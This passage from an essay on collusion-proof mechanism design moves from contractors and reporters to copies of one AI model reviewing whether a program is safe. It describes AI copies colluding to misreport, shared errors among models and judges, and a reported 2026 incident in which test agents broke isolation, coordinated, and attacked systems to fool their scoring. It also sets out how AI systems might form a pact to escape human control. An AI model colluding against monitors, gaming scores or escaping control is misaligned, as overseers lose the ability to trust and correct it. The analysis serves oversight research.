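A cheap contractor still expects (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5 and an expensive one (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5. The authority now pays 4 in total whatever they say, so it loses nothing if they lie together. Che and Kim claim only that collusion does no harm, not that this prevents it. Unwanted equilibria do no harm either, because the authority keeps 8 in all of them once both contractors have signed.

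The authority could also pay 4 to a consortium and let it choose who does the work. Che and Kim give a similar example, in which two suppliers have costs spread evenly between 0 and 1. In an ordinary auction, the lower bidder wins and receives the higher bid, so the buyer pays 2/3 on average. If the suppliers collude, they can raise the price to 1. The buyer can instead pay a fixed 2/3 to the higher bidder, who then pays the lower bidder the amount of the lower bid to do the job.

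Che and Kim conclude that, with uncorrelated types, the threat of collusion does not make it more attractive for the authority to hand the contracting over to one of the two contractors. Delegating in this way leaves the authority worse off unless it can observe how much each contractor produces and the contractor in charge has to sign before talking to the other.

### When the colluders want a different decision

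Suppose the repair is worth only 8. It is still worth doing when both contractors have a cost of 6, but the authority does better by not repairing the bridge in that case. Always repairing it would produce an average gain of 5, but the authority would have to leave contractors with a cost of 2 a total of 1 on average to stop them from claiming a cost of 6, so it would keep 4. If it repairs the bridge only when at least one contractor is cheap, it can offer 2 for the job and keep 6 three-quarters of the time, or 4.5 on average.

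Under the rearranged payments, the authority always keeps 4.5 and the contractors share the rest. They would now like the repair to go ahead every time, since that would leave them 0.5 to share. But the third party doesn't know their costs either, and he would need at least 1 to get honest answers from them, so the pact cannot finance itself. Che and Kim explain that, in general, the colluders cannot afford any other decision because the designer has already chosen the one that leaves her the most after paying for honest reports.

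The contractors' case depends on a repaired bridge being worth the same to the authority whatever the repairs cost the contractors. In Che and Kim's model, the designer's benefit likewise depends only on the decision, not on the state. But the inspectors in earlier examples know whether the bridge is safe, which determines what opening it is worth to the authority. Since the authority cannot tell from the decision what it has gained or lost, it cannot guarantee itself a fixed payoff by rearranging payments. To do that, it would have to see the consequences later and be able to charge the inspectors for them.

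### Two reporters whose information is correlated

If reporters act alone, correlation between their private information helps the designer, because she can remove their whole gain from that information by making each reporter's payment depend on what the others report. Laffont and Martimort (2000) study how much of this advantage remains when two reporters can collude, using the example of a public good such as street lighting.

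Suppose a town provides $x$ hours of lighting at a cost of $x^2/2$. An hour is worth 4 or 6 to Gita, and 4 or 6 to Hugo, with equal probability. The town cares about their welfare, but each unit it spends costs society 1.25, because taxes elsewhere do some damage. If it knew both values, it would provide 12 hours if both are high, 10 if one is, and 8 if neither is. The table lists the hours in the same order, calculated with Laffont and Martimort's formulas.

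| Chance that their values agree | Hours without collusion | Hours with collusion | Expected gain of someone with a high value, without and with collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no correlation) | 12, 9.6, 7.2 | 12, 9.6, 7.2 | 16.8 and 16.8 |
| 51% | 12, 10, 8 | 12, 9.59, 7.22 | 0 and 16.8 |
| 60% | 12, 10, 8 | 12, 9.46, 7.39 | 0 and 17.0 |

Without correlation, the town has to let a person with a high value keep some of the benefit, because that person could otherwise claim a low value and pay less. It reduces the lighting for people who report low values to make this lie less attractive. If Gita and Hugo cannot collude, even slight correlation removes the problem, and the best policy jumps to the full-information one. If they can collude, the best policy at 51% is almost the same as at 50%.

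The reason is that bets on weakly correlated values have to be very large, so some combinations of reports earn the pair a huge total reward and others a huge penalty. Colluders would choose the combination that pays best. To prevent this, the town must ensure that two people with high values don't gain by claiming that one is low, and that a mixed pair doesn't gain by claiming that both are low. Both constraints bind, and with weak correlation they are the same as if Gita and Hugo knew each other's values, so their secrecy toward each other doesn't help the town prevent these lies.

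*Collusion-Proof Mechanism Design in Two-Agent Nonlinear Pricing Environments* (Meng and Tian, 2014) studies two colluding buyers who can also resell goods to each other. Collusion again hurts the seller when the buyers' types are correlated. The jump at zero correlation returns here, because as positive correlation fades to zero, the seller's payoff stays below what she could achieve with no correlation.

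### Almost perfect correlation

When the reporters' values nearly always agree, the designer can almost reach the full-information result despite collusion if she cancels the project whenever their reports differ.

In the lighting example, suppose Gita's and Hugo's values agree 98% of the time. If one reports a high value and the other a low one, the town provides no light and fines whoever reported the high value 766. Someone with a low value always breaks even, and two people with high values gain 16 each. Gita expects to gain about 0.3 if her value is high, because there is a 2% chance that Hugo's is low and she has to pay the fine.

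A mixed pair would like to avoid this by both reporting low values. They would get almost 8 hours of light and pay no fine. To arrange this, the third party has to find out when their values differ. But if Gita has a high value and tells him it is low, then whatever Hugo's value is, he will have both of them report low values and she will gain 16. She would gain the same by telling him the truth, so she is indifferent.

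A small extra payment, a step Jeon uses in a related model, then makes the pact fail. The town pays a small bonus to both people when both report high values, and to a person who reports a low value when the partner reports a high one. Under the pact, a mixed pair gives up the low-value member's bonus, so the other member has to compensate him. That makes it slightly better to claim a low value, so Gita now prefers to lie to the third party, who can no longer tell when the pair is mixed.

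This is the clearest case of a designer exploiting the colluders' own incentive problem, but it works only by a small margin. The pact would save a mixed pair a fine of 766, and it fails only because Gita is tempted to deceive her partner for a tiny bonus. If the friends even slightly preferred to be honest with each other, the pact would hold. A larger bonus would deter the pact more strongly, but the town would have to pay it to both of them nearly half the time.

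It also matters that neither can prove what his value is. Laffont and Martimort find that if the two know each other's values, the town does best to ignore part of what they say and provide the same amount of light whether one or both report low values.

| At 98% agreement | Hours if both, one or neither has a high value | Expected gain of someone with a high value |
|---|---|---|
| no collusion | 12, 10, 8 | 0 |
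| colluders hide their values | 12, 0, 7.98 | 0.3 |
| colluders know each other's values | 12, 7.29, 7.29 | 14.6 |

### Three or more reporters

When types are correlated, Che and Kim's method generally fails with two reporters, which fits Laffont and Martimort's result, but it usually works with three or more. The designer needs payments that preserve what each reporter expects from every possible report and also keep her own payoff constant. With two reporters who have two types each, she must choose 8 payments to satisfy 12 equations. Adding a third reporter with three types raises the number of payments to 36 but the number of equations only to 29.

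Some equations can conflict, so counting alone doesn't prove that a solution exists. Che and Kim's condition requires two reporters whose possible lies affect the overall pattern of reports in different ways. Almost all distributions of types meet this condition when there are four or more reporters, or three if at least one has more than two types. The designer can then take the reporters' whole gain even if all of them collude, as she could with bets if they acted alone.

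Che and Kim's result for correlated types covers a pact among all the reporters and leaves open what smaller groups could do. A pair within a larger panel may still be able to profit at the expense of the rest, so the result is consistent with Guo's finding that correlation often fails to deter groups.

### When reporters cannot bear large losses

The rearranged payments expose the reporters to risk. In the contractors' example, if both have a cost of 6, the one who does the repair receives 2 and loses 4. A risk-averse contractor would want extra pay to accept this risk, and a poor one might not be able to cover the loss. Che and Kim acknowledge that collusion then has a real cost. The designer's own risk aversion is not a problem, because her payoff is certain.

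Jeon shows that limits on losses don't always make collusion harmful. In his model, two divisions of a firm make parts that are useful only in equal numbers, and either division can walk away if it would lose money. The firm cannot take the divisions' whole gain even without collusion, but he finds that collusion doesn't make the firm worse off if the divisions hide their costs from each other. This holds whatever the correlation between their costs, though when positive correlation is strong, the proof also requires two conditions. Both divisions having low costs must be more likely than a particular one having low costs and the other high costs, and the difference between high and low costs must be small.

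For example, suppose each division's unit cost is 4 or 5. Both costs are low 40% of the time and both are high 40% of the time, and the firm's revenue from one more unit is $40-q$ when it produces $q$. His formulas give the following plan.

| Costs | Output | Profit of a cheap division | Profit of an expensive division |
|---|---|---|---|
| both cheap | 32 | 29.5 | – |
| one of each | 27 | 19.5 | 0 |
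| both expensive | 29.5 | – | 0 |

Output is lowest when the costs differ, because a cheap division that pretends to be expensive will usually end up in that case. A mixed pair could raise the cheap division's profit from 19.5 to 29.5 by claiming that both are expensive. But if a third party arranges this, a cheap division can also get 29.5 every time by telling the third party that it is expensive. As in the lighting example, a small bonus makes it prefer this lie. The firm can therefore stick to its plan at almost no extra cost, without the huge fines that Laffont and Martimort need.

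### When reporters talk before they sign

So far, the reporters have accepted the mechanism before they could collude. Che and Kim point out that their method can fail if the reporters first agree on whether to take part. With a repair worth 12, the authority pays the contractors 4 in total. A contractor with a cost of 6 is willing to sign because he expects to break even. But if two such contractors tell each other their costs before signing, they learn that they would lose 2 between them, and both stay away. The authority then gets 8 only three-quarters of the time, or 6 on average.

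*Efficient Collusion in Optimal Auctions* (Dequiedt 2006) studies how a seller can best respond to this when there are two bidders, each with two possible values. It finds that the bidders can collude as well as if they were one person who knew both values. For the contractors, this means that the authority in effect faces one firm whose cost is the lower of the two. Its best offer is 2, which produces a repair three-quarters of the time and leaves the authority 7.5, compared with 8 without collusion. If the repair is worth 20, the best offer is 6 and the authority keeps 14 instead of 16.

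Hidden information doesn't help the seller here because of what happens to a bidder who refuses to join the pact. To make refusal attractive, the seller would have to promise a good deal to a bidder who turns up alone, but the colluders could then get that deal by sending only one bidder. The pact can also require its remaining member to act in whatever way hurts the refuser most.

Other models give more hopeful results. Pavlov (2008), in *Auction design in the presence of collusion*, shows that in some settings a seller can earn as much as she would without collusion, even if bidders coordinate both their bids and their participation. Che and Kim (2007), in *Optimal collusion-proof auctions*, find that this is possible if at least one bidder doesn't collude, if there are several cartels, or if the best auction without collusion would sometimes leave the object unsold. The last condition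 holds in the contractors' example with a repair worth 8. The authority can offer 2 to anyone who will do the job, and two expensive contractors gain nothing by agreeing to stay away, since neither would have accepted.

Dequiedt attributes the difference to two assumptions in the other models. They allow a continuous range of values, while his model allows only two. More importantly, they assume that if someone refuses the pact, everyone goes back to acting independently, with the same beliefs as before. A designer can rely on those models' favorable results only if the colluders cannot punish someone who refuses to join.

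Quesada (2002), in *Modeling collusion as an informed principal problem*, replaces the third party with one of the two colluders, who makes the other a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If he makes the offer after both have signed the designer's contract, the designer again loses nothing. If he makes it before they sign and can commit to a punishment, she does lose, but less than if she faced a single firm. She benefits because he gives up some of the joint gain to pay his partner less. Her best contract treats the two unequally and pays more to the one who makes the offer.

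### When only some reporters collude

A colluding group that leaves out some reporters can profit at their expense as well as the designer's. If the excluded reporters expect this, they may lie or refuse to take part, and the designer's fixed payoff is no longer secure.

Che and Kim offer a remedy for uncorrelated types when the designer knows two people who will belong to any colluding group that forms. Suppose a third contractor competes with the original two, who are known to work together. The authority pays the third contractor by a rule that makes honesty best for him, whatever the others report. The authority also keeps a fixed amount of the repair's value, and the original two share the rest. If their lies raise his pay, the extra comes out of their share, and if their lies lower it, he is still no worse off than if he had stayed out.

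The authority doesn't need to know whether the third contractor has joined the pact, but it must name two members correctly. A rule of this kind must also exist for the decision it wants. Che and Kim note that such a rule exists in many standard auction and pricing problems with uncorrelated types.

### When colluders already know each other's information

Two people who share an office or have worked together for years may not need a third party to find out what the other knows. The designer then loses the advantage of their distrust, as in the lighting example at 98% agreement. Jeon's firm has the same difficulty if its divisions know each other's costs. It can no longer produce less in the mixed case, where their costs differ, than when both are expensive, because divisions with different costs will always claim whichever case suits them better. The firm still loses nothing if its best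 plan doesn't require producing less in the mixed case, which is true whenever the correlation is negative or weakly positive.

A fixed payoff is more robust because it doesn't depend on what the colluders can learn or how they divide their gains. If the two contractors discover each other's costs after signing, the authority still pays 4 and gets its repair. If they know the costs before signing, two expensive contractors will refuse even without a pact, since each knows he would lose on average. This mechanism therefore depends most on whether the reporters commit before they learn about each other.

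## Copies of one AI model as reporters

Collusion is easiest for reporters who already know each other's information and want the same thing. Copies of one AI model can come close to meeting both conditions. Suppose a company asks a hundred copies of the same model whether a new program is safe to release. The company is the designer and the copies are the reporters. The theory requires only a ranking of outcomes that predicts what each copy will report, whether or not the model has preferences in the ordinary sense.

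### When every copy ranks the outcomes alike

Suppose all the copies share one ranking in each state, described by a single function $u(a,\theta)$, and let $R$ be the mechanism's range, with finitely many outcomes. Every strong equilibrium outcome must be weakly Pareto optimal within $R$, and when reporters rank everything alike, only their common favourites pass this test. Messages that produce a favourite are also a strong equilibrium, because no group can reach anything better. The strong equilibrium outcomes in state $\theta$ are therefore exactly

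$$\{a \in R : u(a,\theta) \ge u(b,\theta)\ \text{for every } b \in R\}.$$

A single copy that chose directly from the menu $R$ would pick from the same set. Under any mechanism, a hundred copies give the designer no more control over the outcome than one copy with a menu. They can still save time by reading a hundred files at once.

In the release decision, the states are "safe" and "unsafe" and the outcomes are "ship" and "hold". The company wants to ship if the program is safe and hold if it is not. If the copies prefer "ship" in both states, any mechanism that can produce "ship" always ships, and any other mechanism always holds. If the copies have the same preferences as the company, the company gets what it wants by asking one of them.

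Stopping the copies from coordinating doesn't help the company implement a rule that picks one outcome per state. Messages that produce the copies' common favourite are always a Nash equilibrium, so full implementation in Nash equilibrium also requires the rule to pick that favourite. If the program ships only when every copy asks for it, unanimous "hold" is a second Nash equilibrium, but it is an equilibrium in both states, so the company learns nothing from it.

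A better menu of options can help. Suppose an unsafe program fails 60% of the time after release and a safe one fails 5% of the time. The company offers to release the program on the condition that it will retire the model if the program fails. Retirement would lower the copies' payoff by 5 on their own scale.

| Outcome | Copies' payoff if safe | Copies' payoff if unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ship | 1 | 1 |
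| hold | 0 | 0 |
| ship, and retire the model after a failure | 0.75 | −2 |

If the menu contains only the last two outcomes, the copies choose to ship the program if it is safe and hold it if it is unsafe. This still needs only one copy, but the company has to see failures when they happen, and the threat of retirement has to affect the copies' choices.

The result is the same under coalition-proofness. If the copies' messages would produce an outcome other than their shared favourite, they can all switch to messages that produce the favourite. Unlike Cleo, who had a reason to betray Ben, no copy can then gain by leaving the plan, so the deviation is self-enforcing.

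### Copies that each want their own reward

The result changes if each copy cares about its own score. Suppose two copies review the program and each reports "safe" or "unsafe". If they agree, the company does what they recommend. If they disagree, it runs an audit that always finds the truth, and the copy that was wrong loses 1 point to the other. Each copy also gains $v$ if the program ships. The payoffs for an unsafe program are as follows.

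| | Second says "unsafe" | Second says "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| First says "unsafe" | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |
| First says "safe" | −1, 1 | $v$, $v$ |

If $v = 0$, honesty is a dominant strategy in both states. The two payoffs also always add to zero, so no joint lie can make both copies better off. Honest reporting is therefore a strong equilibrium, and the company makes the right decision without having to carry out the audit. With three copies, zero-sum payments alone would not rule out profitable joint lies, because two copies could gain while the third loses.

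If $v$ is between 0 and 1, honesty is still dominant, but both copies would gain by agreeing to call an unsafe program safe. Either could then raise its payoff from $v$ to 1 by telling the truth, so honest reporting is coalition-proof but not a strong equilibrium. If $v$ is 1 or more, neither copy gains by breaking the agreement, so honest reporting is neither coalition-proof nor a strong equilibrium. The company can make it coalition-proof again by raising the transfer above $v$.

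This only works if each copy puts more weight on its own payoff than on the other copy's. Suppose each copy adds $\lambda$ times the other's payoff to its own. Keeping the pact is then worth $(1+\lambda)v$, and breaking it is worth $1-\lambda$. With $v = 1/2$, the pact holds if $\lambda$ is at least 1/3. With $\lambda = 1$, the transfers cancel out and the copies again prefer the same outcome.

### Which obstacles to collusion remain

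Secrets between colluders can make a side contract too hard to arrange. Copies that have read the same material have no secrets from each other, and copies that have read different files but rank the outcomes alike have no reason to keep any. Copies may still distrust each other if each pursues its own reward and cannot see what the others have read. Even then, Laffont and Martimort's method of exploiting distrust between reporters who almost always agree worked only by a tiny margin.

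When $v$ is between 0 and 1, the company is protected because each copy gains by breaking an agreement to call the unsafe program safe. But this argument treats the other copy's report as fixed, and two copies with the same prompt will usually make the same choice. Suppose a copy treats its own choice as evidence about the other's and expects them to match with probability $p$. Calling the unsafe program safe is then worth $pv-(1-p)$, and telling the truth is worth $1-p$. With $v = 1/2$, lying is worth more once $p$ exceeds 0.8. To make telling the truth worth more, the company has to raise the transfer from 1 to about 25 if $p$ is 0.99, and to about 250 if $p$ is 0.999. Standard equilibrium concepts rule out this kind of reasoning, so their guarantees do not extend to models that use it.

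Isolating reporters from each other is also weaker protection against copies than against people. Two people who want to tell the same lie usually have to agree on the details beforehand. If an investigator separately asks each which of 100 files they examined first, and each names one at random, their answers match 1% of the time. Two copies with the same prompt may name the same file without exchanging a message. The company can make such matches less likely by giving the copies different prompts or showing each copy the files in a different order.

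Some mechanisms work only if the number of dishonest reporters is limited. Eliaz's mechanism needs 21 reporters to keep ten colluders from gaining. If the reporters are 21 copies of one model, and the model gives false reports in this situation, all 21 may collude. Because copies tend to behave alike, testing one is also more informative about the others than it would be with unrelated reporters. Savva's theorem requires every reporter to be partially honest, which is easier to assume of 21 copies than of 21 strangers. But the theorem applies only to weakly Pareto optimal rules, and a rule that holds unsafe programs fails that condition if the copies always prefer "ship", because they would all be better off shipping.

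### Shared error

Copies can also agree on a false report without colluding, because they have all made the same mistake. A colluder would report differently under different rewards, but an honestly mistaken reporter would not. A reward may make a reporter search more carefully, but no reward can make it reveal a flaw it hasn't noticed.

Suppose each reviewer misses a certain kind of flaw 10% of the time. If three reviewers make their mistakes independently, a majority misses it 2.8% of the time. Three copies that always make the same mistakes miss it 10% of the time. In an intermediate case, all the reviewers miss the flaw together 8% of the time and otherwise err independently. A majority of three then misses it 8.1% of the time, and adding more reviewers cannot bring this below 8%.

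Using different models reduces this problem less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two language models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, one run by Stanford and the other by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

| | Stanford leaderboard | Hugging Face leaderboard |
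|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 60% | 42.3% |
| Agreement if wrong answers were random | 33.3% | 12.7% |

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a company raised models' agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they had different makers and architectures. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. Some of the agreement may arise because certain wrong answers are easy to mistake for the right one, rather than because the models have something in common, but the effect on a company that counts their votes is the same either way.

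Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that also takes account of how confident the models are. It compares the observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ with the agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ expected of two independent models with the same accuracy:

$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and are always certain of their answers. If they were independent, they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or about 65%, of the questions. If they actually agree on 80%, $\kappa_p$ is about 0.42.

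Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Like Kim and colleagues, they used multiple-choice tests and models that newer ones have since surpassed. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) finds the same problem in legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. The study attributes the poor result to shared errors. Weaker models must also have lowered the vote's accuracy, but 15 independent models that were each right 75% of the time would reach about 98% by majority vote.

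Shared errors also affect models that check other models' work. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 other models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. After controlling for the accuracy of the judged model, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge marked 71% of answers correct for a smaller model from its own family and 67% for a model from another family, but on the multiple-choice version of the questions, the first model scored 41% and the second 51%. These are correlations, and Goel and colleagues say that proving causation would require a way to make a model less similar without making it less capable.

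Kim and colleagues show how this can happen without favouritism. They used one model as the judge, treating its answers as the answer key and marking other models against them. A wrong answer then counts as right whenever the judge makes the same mistake. As a result, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. A judge would give an exact copy of itself a perfect score, however many mistakes they shared.

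### Paying copies to inform on each other

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to language models. Several models answer the same question, and a separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely each answer is. Model $s$ earns a score for how much its answer $A_s$ helps the expert predict another model's answer $A_t$:

$$\log \Pr(A_t \mid A_s) - \log \Pr(A_t).$$

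If the models and the expert start from the same probabilities, honesty is a Bayesian equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher expected score.

The main experiment used four copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, one of them instructed to deceive, and an expert about sixty times smaller. Qiu and colleagues scored answers to questions from a set of about 37,000, then used the scores to retrain a version of the model that they had previously trained to deceive. Retraining restored most of the accuracy that version had lost. In further tests, asking a small model to judge the answers did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

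These results show that a weak overseer can catch a lone liar among honest copies. Qiu and colleagues say that their theorems cover only deception by one participant at a time and that collusion needs further research. The theorem also assumes that a model either reports its own answer or transforms it, so it excludes models that ignore the question and report an irrelevant cue, as the weld inspectors did with serial numbers.

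Suppose the expert considers four possible answers equally likely. If honest models agree 80% of the time, and their disagreements are spread evenly over the other three answers, each earns about 0.67 on average. Suppose instead that every copy picks its answer by scrambling the text of the question in the same way. If the expert cannot predict the result but learns that the copies always match, each copy earns $\log 4$, or about 1.39. Human reporters would have to agree on a scrambling rule beforehand, but copies might arrive at the same one independently.

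### Coordination among AI agents

An AI agent is a model that can take actions, such as running programs or sending messages. *Colosseum* (2026) tests whether language-model agents that are supposed to cooperate on a task will form a smaller group and pursue a different goal at the expense of the rest. When the researchers opened a secret channel between some of the agents, most of the models tended to collude without being told to. But agents that used their messages to plan collusion often chose actions that didn't carry out the plan, which the researchers call "collusion on paper".

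A designer cannot rely on an agent failing to carry out a plan in the way she could rely on Cleo's betrayal of Ben, which served Cleo's interests. The agent may fail because it loses track of the plan or doesn't know how to carry it out, and a more capable agent might not have that difficulty.

In July 2026, agents that the AI company OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. In a summary of the same inquiry, under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the main model was an internal one and a second model accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Most of the agents therefore seem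 to have been copies of a single model.

OpenAI scored each agent on its own task, but many had tasks they could not complete honestly, and a general way to fool the scoring program would have helped them all. Their interests therefore largely coincided, as when copies rank the outcomes alike. METR also found that some agents risked their own tasks by running experiments to gain information for the "collective". Some of these agents believed they were already disqualified and so had little to lose. Others may have given weight to the other agents' success, like copies with a positive $\lambda$.

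The number of messages is strong evidence that a designer should not treat isolation as certain just because she intended it. However, the incident did not test any reporting mechanism, because nobody had designed the scoring to set the agents against each other. METR also had to leave much of its transcript analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

### Drexler's case for diverse systems

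Drexler (2019) argues that designers can prevent collusion even among AI systems far more capable than people. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, he considers systems that answer questions, any of which might deceive its users. He denies that such systems would inevitably collude, and lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* reprints the list and adds comments from 2025. The last column of the table applies the list to copies of one model.

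| Makes collusion easier | Makes it harder | Copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| few participants | many participants | more copies may add no independent participant |
| collusion works even if some defect | one defector ruins it | depends on the decision rule |
| similar histories and goals | different histories and opposed goals | similar unless roles and rewards differ |
| free communication | few, controlled channels | less need to communicate |
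| repeated decisions and visible actions | single decisions and little visibility | the designer can start each copy afresh |
| everyone knows all this | participants lack this knowledge | each copy can infer much of it from its own case |

Drexler argues that the conditions in the second column also make good engineering sense. Several different systems can propose answers while others look for faults, so a single critic may be enough to expose a deception. Each system needs only the information and contacts for its task, and can treat every problem as new. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* extends this to large projects, where competing systems draw up plans, people choose among the plans with help from AI critics, specialised agents carry out the work, and other systems monitor it.

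The theory supports much of this reasoning. Ada could keep an unsafe bridge closed over Ben and Cleo's objections because her goals differed from theirs and the unanimity rule gave her a veto. But a critic with a veto can also block a good decision by mistake, and adding critics makes this more likely.

One objection is that systems with different goals can still share an interest in escaping human control. Suppose each of two systems values controlling the world's resources at 1, and values either being shut down or losing everything to the other system at 0. Both would rather take an even chance of control, worth 1/2, than let people shut them down. A pact to escape would not be worth making only if each system disliked the other's victory as much as it valued its own, because an even chance would then be worth 0, the same as being shut down. This zero-sum condition made honesty a strong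 equilibrium in the two-copy review, but it is much harder to achieve for everything a system might want than for points in a test.

Such a pact also has to be enforceable. Once people are out of the way, the system that loses the draw has a strong reason to fight, and if both systems expect this, the pact may not really offer them an even chance. Greater intelligence could help them commit to the pact, but it could also help the critics that the designer sets against them, and Drexler says that his argument doesn't assume any limit on intelligence. He claims that some arrangements prevent collusion, so finding one that fails doesn't refute him. The incident at Hugging Face doesn't refute him either, since those agents had long-running tasks, could act on what they learned from each other and had largely common interests.

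The attack shows that having many agents gives little protection when the other conditions are missing. About 500 of the agents that used the message board did not join, in some cases perhaps because they were not running at the time, and the attack went ahead without them. To benefit from a defector, the designer needs a rule that lets one dissenting report stop the decision or trigger an audit.

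A more practical objection is that a few companies' models now do much of the work that Drexler assigned to separate systems, so the proposer and critic may be copies of one model with different instructions. Instructions can make copies behave differently, as they did when Qiu and colleagues told one of four copies to deceive. But that copy was following its instructions, and the experiment doesn't show whether a copy told to criticise another copy would do so if both ranked "ship" above "hold".

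Choosing critics from different developers makes them less likely to share a goal, but they may still share errors. The studies of similarity measure models' answers, not their goals. Two models can make the same mistakes even if each gains whenever the other loses, and rewarding them for exposing each other won't reveal a flaw that neither can detect.
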